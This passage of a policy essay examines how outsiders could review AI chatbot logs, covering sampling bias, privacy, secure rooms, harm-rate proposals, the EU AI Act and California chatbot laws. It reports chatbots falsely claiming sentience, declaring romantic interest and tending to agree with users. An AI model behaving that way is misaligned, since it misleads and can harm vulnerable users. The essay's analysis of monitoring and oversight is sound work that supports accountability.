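WildChat includes ordinary requests as well as failures, so researchers can calculate a failure rate within the collection. But that rate applies to people who used this website knowing that it recorded their conversations. People with paid ChatGPT accounts had little reason to use it, and the recording gave people in a crisis good reason to avoid it. OpenAI found that public collections could still help forecast how a new model would behave, so they are useful for comparing models on the same conversations even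 if they misstate how common a problem is.

Other people publish their own conversations by creating a link that anyone can open. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 of these conversations in *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations* (2025) and found that ChatGPT began its replies with words such as "yes" almost ten times as often as with words such as "no". This is consistent with a tendency to agree, but "yes" is also the correct answer to many questions. People also choose which conversations to share, and may prefer those in which the chatbot was helpful, funny or alarming. A dangerous but dull mistake would seldom appear among the shared conversations, especially if the user never noticed it.

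A third approach starts with users who say a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 such people, many of them from a support group. They labelled about 390,000 messages using 28 categories. About 15 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and about 21 per cent of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were more common in longer conversations.

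These logs average about 20,000 messages per person, so researchers can study changes over time that Anthropic could not see by rating each conversation separately. But recruiting the 19 people was a form of passive reporting, so the logs probably leave out people who still believed the chatbot's claims or had died.

The study therefore can't show what share of users suffer this kind of harm. Nor can it show that claims of sentience cause delusions, because it had no comparison group of equally heavy users who came to no harm. The large number of messages doesn't help with either problem, since the sample is still 19 people. A company could make that comparison by checking how often the same patterns occur in a random sample of its long conversations.

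### Conversations that no longer exist

Even an outsider with full permission can't read deleted conversations. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations that users had deleted or chosen not to save, along with nearly all logs from its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. If people are more likely to delete conversations about illness or suicide, a sample of the remaining ones will understate how often these subjects come up.

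AI developers also offer some business customers "zero data retention" contracts, under which the developer keeps neither the prompts nor the replies. If a hospital uses a model on these terms, only the hospital may have a record of the model's mistakes. OpenAI told the court that it did not possess or control the logs of ChatGPT's enterprise customers, so the publishers could not get these logs from OpenAI. An outsider would have to ask each customer, and some may not keep logs either.

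A company that deletes conversations quickly could first set aside a small random sample. If it handled a billion conversations a week and kept one in 10,000, it would have 100,000 a week to study. It would still have to delete conversations from the sample when users asked, but it could record how many it had deleted and how a classifier had labelled them. It could then tell whether the deleted conversations were unusual. Keeping only the labels would protect privacy better, but nobody could later check them or search for a failure that the classifier had not covered.

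### Data protection and trade secrets

Privacy law may require a company to delete records it would like to keep. European law, for instance, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. In May 2025, an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users or privacy laws required it to delete (Wang, 2025). The order could therefore conflict with OpenAI's duties to users in other countries. The court ended the requirement for new conversations that autumn.

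Conversations often concern other people, so the user's consent doesn't settle every privacy question. Someone who asks a chatbot whether their partner is abusive may paste in months of the partner's messages. If the user donates that conversation, researchers receive those messages without the partner's permission. Removing them would protect the partner but might leave reviewers unable to judge the chatbot's answer.

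Companies also have their own secrets to protect. The public copy of the publishers' motion blacks out the number of conversations that OpenAI deleted and many details of its search tools. Some of this could help competitors, but without the redacted information outsiders can't assess the dispute over the sample.

OpenAI argues that conversations can be sensitive even without users' names, noting that people use ChatGPT to develop trading strategies and conduct investigative journalism. The Times supported that point when it claimed journalists' privilege, a legal protection for their sources and working material, over logs from a tool called ChatExplorer. The newspaper could still reasonably protect its reporters while asking for strangers' conversations with the names removed.

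A protective order lets the parties to a lawsuit examine secret material but restricts what the public learns. A contract for research on failures could keep technical details confidential while guaranteeing researchers the right to publish failure rates, sample sizes and descriptions of each problem. A company could ask researchers to delay publication while it fixes a security flaw, but it should not be able to suppress an unfavourable failure rate.

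### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification can fail because people describe themselves in ordinary sentences. In 2006, the internet company AOL published search queries from 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one woman from her searches. OpenAI has cited this example to the newspaper's lawyers. A chatbot conversation may be easier to trace, because a user can explain their job, family and illness at length. For example, a user who writes that she is the only heart surgeon in her town can be identified without her name.

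*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found personally identifiable information in 48 per cent of the translation requests it studied in WildChat and 16 per cent of the requests to edit code. People had probably pasted in letters or files without realising they were disclosing personal information. The paper also found intimate subjects, such as sexual preferences and drug use, that software looking only for names and addresses would miss.

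If each of 20 million conversations contained one identifying detail, software that removed 99.9 per cent of them would still leave 20,000. Reading a few thousand conversations would show roughly how accurate the software was but would find only a handful of the people still exposed. The protective order is therefore an important second safeguard, because it forbids the recipients to publish or misuse what the software misses.

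Removing more text also destroys evidence, as happened with the 19 billion redactions. A reviewer can't tell whether ChatGPT recommended a dangerous dose if the software has removed the medicine, the dose and the patient's age. Consistent substitutes would preserve more of the meaning, such as "Person 1" for a name throughout a conversation, or an age range for an exact age. The reviewer could then follow who did what, although an unusual story might still identify someone.

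### Users who know that someone may read

People may say less to a chatbot if they expect strangers to read the conversation. OpenAI cited a published opinion that releasing logs would destroy the candour that makes chatbots useful for mental health, legal and financial problems. This is plausible, but it is an opinion, not a measurement of what users did. OpenAI could measure the effect by comparing the share of conversations on sensitive subjects before and after the court order became widely known, using countries where few people heard about the order as a comparison group.

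The logs would also become less representative if users became less candid in saved conversations. Suppose 0.15 per cent of users show signs of suicidal planning in saved conversations. If a fifth of them switched to a mode that doesn't save conversations, the measured share would fall to 0.12 per cent. The company might report an improvement although just as many people were in danger, and the conversations it most needed to review would be missing from the logs it samples.

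A lawyer quoted by the ABA Journal warned that courts may one day obtain people's chatbot conversations regardless of their privacy settings. The warning is partly right, since Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve even conversations that users wanted to delete. But the publishers complain that billions of deleted or unsaved conversations no longer exist. Users would learn more from being told how long the company keeps each kind of conversation, and who may read it, than from a general warning.

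### Secure rooms, company searches and consent

A secure room lets outsiders analyse records without taking them away. OpenAI set up something similar for the news publishers suing it, who could inspect its training data in a single room in San Francisco on laptops it provided. The publishers said the inspection was disrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week, and that OpenAI engineers later erased programs and search results from one of the machines. Whatever the cause, a company that controls the building, computers and software can slow an inspection without refusing it.

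An independent host would reduce that problem. Government statistics offices already let approved researchers analyse confidential records on controlled computers, and the offices check that the results identify nobody before releasing them. An AI company could send a de-identified sample to such a host. Researchers could then run their own classifiers and read random conversations, and so find failures that the company had not thought to count.

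The company could also run the researchers' queries itself and return only totals. This exposes fewer people, and three outside institutions have already studied Claude this way through Anthropic's tool Clio. But, as Data Privacy and Security Insider points out about OpenAI's proposal, a party that controls the search tools also controls what the other side can verify. Researchers could check such a search by planting test cases in the logs, as long as these included paraphrases and unusual wording as well as obvious cases.

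Researchers who rely on users' consent can get a better sample if they don't wait for volunteers. A company could invite randomly selected users to share past conversations with an outside team, and publish how many agreed. The conversations would have to predate the invitation, because people might write differently if they knew they would be asked to share them.

Refusals would still leave much uncertainty about how common a failure is. If 20 per cent of those invited agreed and 2 per cent of them had experienced a particular failure, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 0.4 to 80.4 per cent. The upper figure assumes that everyone who refused had experienced it, which is very unlikely. The company could narrow the range by comparing the age, amount of use and classifier labels of those who agreed and those who refused, without showing outsiders the conversations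 of anyone who had refused.

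## Proposals and laws for routine log review

Outsiders who want to read AI logs usually need an invitation, a court order or users' consent. Some researchers have proposed making outside review routine, and laws in Europe and California require companies to keep logs, monitor their products or undergo audits. One proposal relies on sampling conversations, but none of the laws clearly requires anyone to read a random sample.

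In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that companies should publish how often their chatbots cause each kind of harm. Stein and colleagues want governments to collect data from companies and link that data to evidence of harm. Sidhu and colleagues offer guidelines for companies that monitor their own systems.

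| Proposal | Who selects the records | Who reads them | Published results | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The company, by sampling | Software, then staff or experts | Rate of each harm, and how well safeguards work | None named |
| Stein and colleagues | Companies, at a government's request, and users who donate chats | Government staff or outside researchers | Left open | The government |
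| Sidhu and colleagues | Automated monitors | Staff, for severe alerts | Left open | Possibly auditors, if detection is too slow |

### Publishing harm rates

Narayanan and Kapoor model their proposal on the reports that social media companies publish about harmful posts. For each kind of harm, an AI company would explain how it defines and detects the harm, say how often it occurred, and assess its own safeguards. The reports would cover people who use a chatbot to harm others, people who rely on wrong answers, and harmful output that nobody asked for, such as a false accusation against a real person. For openly released models, the companies that host them would report instead of the developers.

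The essay argues that this is affordable because a company needs only a small sample to calculate a rate. Software would pick out conversations about law or medicine, for example, and an expert would judge the answers. This division makes sense because software can recognise a legal question much more easily than it can recognise bad legal advice.

A small sample is enough to measure common errors. If 5 per cent of a chatbot's legal answers are wrong, experts who check 1,000 randomly chosen legal conversations can estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. At ten minutes per conversation, the review would take about 170 hours. But for a harm as rare as 1 in 6,000 conversations, the company would have to rely on software for most of the judgments.

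OpenAI's figures on distressed users from October 2025 met only part of this standard, because they did not include a rate of bad answers.

### Linking use to harm

Stein and colleagues point out that different organisations hold different pieces of the evidence. A company that hosts a model knows how much people use it, the maker of an application knows what they use it for, and the harm may appear only in employment figures or a hospital's records. Governments could ask for usage by industry and region, the purpose of requests, and the number of requests a model declined.

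These data would allow incident counts to be converted into rates. Suppose a government receives 40 complaints about one chatbot's benefits advice and 30 about another's. If the first gave such advice in 2 million conversations and the second in 200,000, the complaint rates are 20 and 150 per million conversations. The second chatbot's higher rate could mean that its advice is worse or that its users are more likely to complain. Someone would have to read a sample of both chatbots' answers to find out.

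Most of the suggested data are totals, which show how often a model declined requests but not whether it should have. The list also includes anonymised chat logs from users who consent, though Stein and colleagues warn that people who know they are sharing their chats are not a representative sample.

Governments could begin by asking companies to cooperate, but the companies that agree may differ from those that refuse. Stein and colleagues suggest a 2017 British law as a model for AI. The law lets the national statistics office, which already receives aggregated data from payment companies, compel businesses to answer surveys.

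### Guidelines that depend on alerts

Sidhu and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, with closer attention to riskier systems. Companies would record inputs, outputs and model versions in logs that reveal any tampering. Staff would review severe alerts, and companies would recalibrate their monitors regularly and after major changes. None of the guidelines includes random sampling.

This omission makes some of the other guidelines hard to follow. Companies are supposed to set limits for false alarms and missed failures, and to record how many of each occur. They can count false alarms by checking alerts, but they would have to read unflagged records or plant test cases to estimate missed failures.

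The guidelines also ask companies to reduce the average time it takes to detect an incident. Suppose a company has ten incidents and detects only four, each after one day. Its average is one day. If it later searches its old logs and finds the other six, each 100 days after it occurred, the average rises to about 60 days. A company judged on this figure would do better by not searching. Reporting the results of random samples separately would avoid penalising companies for finding old failures.

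Sidhu and colleagues also examined the public safety policies of 11 AI developers. Eight clearly offered rewards to outsiders who find flaws, and six clearly described monitoring their models' output. The other five were vague about monitoring output, including OpenAI, even though it has published results from such monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that the policies are therefore a poor guide to what companies do.

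### Using reports to write triggers

Dai and colleagues would give the people affected by an AI system a larger role. Under their proposal, aggregated individual reporting, anyone affected by a particular system could report a bad experience, and an administrator would look for patterns across the reports that call for action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system (such as a hospital), or an outside group.

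The proposal depends on combining the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to financial companies, which must respond to each one. Academics have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from such patterns. Vaccine reports have been more useful. After doctors noticed individual cases of heart inflammation following Covid-19 vaccination, analysis of the reports showed that the risk was concentrated among younger men.

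Individual reports can reveal problems nobody thought to search for, and an organisation can then search for more cases. Dai and colleagues give the example of clinicians whose feedback shows that an AI note-taking program makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

Suppose clinicians report 30 such mistakes at a hospital where the program has drafted 100,000 notes. The hospital could write a trigger that selects every draft mentioning a scheduled medicine. If it selected 4,000 drafts, staff could compare a random 400 of them with recordings of the visits. If 24 of those contained the mistake, about 240 of the 4,000 would, and clinicians would have reported about one in eight.

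With this design, low participation matters less, because one good report can start a search. False reports also do less damage, because reviewers would check the records before drawing conclusions. This would help with Dai and colleagues' worry that people might flood a reporting system to manipulate it. Their proposal allows for such searches, since it lists further data collection as a possible response to a pattern. A developer could act fastest because it already has the logs, though it could also ignore the reports.

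An organisation that reviews logs only in response to reports will still miss any kind of failure that nobody reports, such as the potentially misleading conversations that Claude's users rated highly. It needs to review random samples to find those.

### Logs under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep records of high-risk systems, but largely lets them decide how to study those records. It has four main provisions on this:

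- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. They must also monitor its operation and tell the provider about risks.
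- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan.

None of these articles requires anyone to read a random sample. Article 72 comes closest, because it requires the provider to gather data even if nobody complains. A provider could include random sampling in its plan, and a regulator with good reason could request the logs and draw its own sample.

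The logs may not contain enough to judge a decision. For example, a recruitment program's event log might show when the program ranked an applicant and which version was running, but not the applicant's CV. A reviewer could find a sudden change in the rankings but couldn't tell whether a particular ranking was fair.

Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Michigan began re-examining its computer's fraud findings in 2016, more than two years after the system made its first decisions. If the state had kept records for only six months, reviewers could not have checked the early cases. The Act's requirement to keep logs for a suitable period may mean keeping them longer for such systems, but providers and regulators could disagree about how long.

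The high-risk rules, postponed in July 2026, will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Even then, they will not cover most conversations with general-purpose chatbots. They might not cover a system like Michigan's either. The Act treats AI that grants or reclaims public benefits as high-risk, but its definition of AI is not meant to include programs that only follow rules written by people.

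### California's chatbot laws

California has two laws on companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots.

The first law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The law doesn't require them to read a random sample of conversations.

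This count will be a poor measure of how well a chatbot responds. Suppose two operators each report 6,000 referrals, but one had 6,500 conversations that called for a referral and the other had 60,000. The first missed 500 and the second missed 54,000. Reviewers could tell them apart by sampling conversations and checking what share of those that needed a referral received one.

The second law, SB 1119 (Adam's Law), requires independent audits of chatbots that children may use. Legislators named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its requirements apply from 1 July 2027.

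Operators will have to assess the risks to children, publish a child safety policy and maintain a crisis procedure. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

Legal summaries differ on when operators must assess risks. Eichen and Leong say they must do so before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, as does National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes the assessments as annual. The difference matters because only an assessment after release can use the new version's logs.

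It is also unclear whether the law allows auditors to read children's conversations or requires them to review a random sample. The answer may depend on the attorney general. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill says the attorney general would have until 1 January 2028 to set standards for auditors' independence and procedures for checking compliance.

An auditor without access to conversations could confirm that a company has a crisis procedure but could not measure how often it fails. Scripted tests like Common Sense Media's would help, but only real conversations could show whether the system misses teenagers who express themselves less directly.

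The law may make it easier to sample children's conversations. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that determine ages will have a list of child accounts that an auditor could sample. Without such a list, the auditor would have to guess which conversations involve children.

The earlier version of the bill also directed the attorney general to set up a public complaint channel and a process for qualified researchers. If the final rules include both, auditors could use complaints to decide what to search for, and researchers could check the results. But GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a summary from a service that tracks legislation, says the audit reports are confidential. If so, parents would not learn from them how often a chatbot failed.

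### A model for researchers' access

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for a company's non-public data without the company's invitation. It covers very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers must be studying certain risks to society, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge.

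If the regulator approves the request, the company must provide the data. The company can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The law gives researchers a way to request a random sample, but it doesn't require anyone to read one. It covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine.

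A similar rule for AI could let researchers investigate failures unrelated to a lawsuit or the company's own priorities. But chatbot conversations are usually more private than social media posts, so regulators might have to restrict researchers to reading them in a secure room.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work within the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. It is not yet clear whether the evaluators may read logs from live use, and the promises do not appear to require a random sample.

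Evaluators who can only test models may find dangerous behaviour, but they won't know how often it affects ordinary users. Access to some logs may not be enough either if evaluators, like the outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack, can't search the company's systems themselves. They would be more independent if they could draw their own samples and publish failure rates without the company's approval.

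The promises are also voluntary. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, concludes that social media companies' voluntary commitments largely failed to address harm and that a lack of public data delayed action. It recommends laws requiring transparency from chatbot companies but says many of the possible policies are untested. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws.

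### Cost

Companies will probably object to the cost of routine review. Having experts check 1,000 legal conversations at $100 an hour might cost about $17,000, but repeating this for ten kinds of harm in ten languages would cost $1.7 million. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies would have to hire experts and cover more languages, but reply that AI companies already impose costs on others and that many employ moderators who could do part of the work.

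Small companies have a stronger objection to the cost, because a start-up would have to read about as many conversations as OpenAI to measure the same failure rate with the same precision. Lawmakers could use a size threshold, like the one in the Digital Services Act, to require large samples only from large services and accept less precise estimates from others.

Who pays for a review also affects its quality. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor if the incentives are wrong. Dai and colleagues point out that many outside audits depend on foundation grants and that some projects have closed. A regulator could collect a fee from companies and choose the reviewers itself, so that reviewers would not depend on the company they were checking.

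### Surveillance

Log review can also expose people who have done nothing to cause concern. If a company handles a billion conversations a week and staff read a random 10,000, each conversation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being read. The risk to any one user is small, but the 10,000 conversations may still include many intimate details. Stein and colleagues would limit access to as few employees as possible and remove personal data.

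Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting less personal data can make an incident's cause harder to trace. A company could let reviewers see the full text briefly in a secure system, then keep only their labels and a de-identified copy. Governments would seldom need the conversations themselves, and a law could bar them from investigating users with any they did receive.

### Gaming

Companies that must publish failure rates have a reason to find fewer failures. Stein and colleagues raise this concern about misuse statistics. American states biased their own reviews of food benefits when money depended on the results. An AI company could define a harm narrowly, tell reviewers to recheck only the cases already marked as failures, or raise the threshold at which its classifier flags a conversation.

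An outside reviewer can make it harder for a company to hide failures by drawing the sample and rechecking a random part of the company's labels, including conversations it marked as clean. The reviewer could also plant test cases. Regulators should penalise companies for failing to search or for hiding results, but not for reporting more failures after they improve their search.
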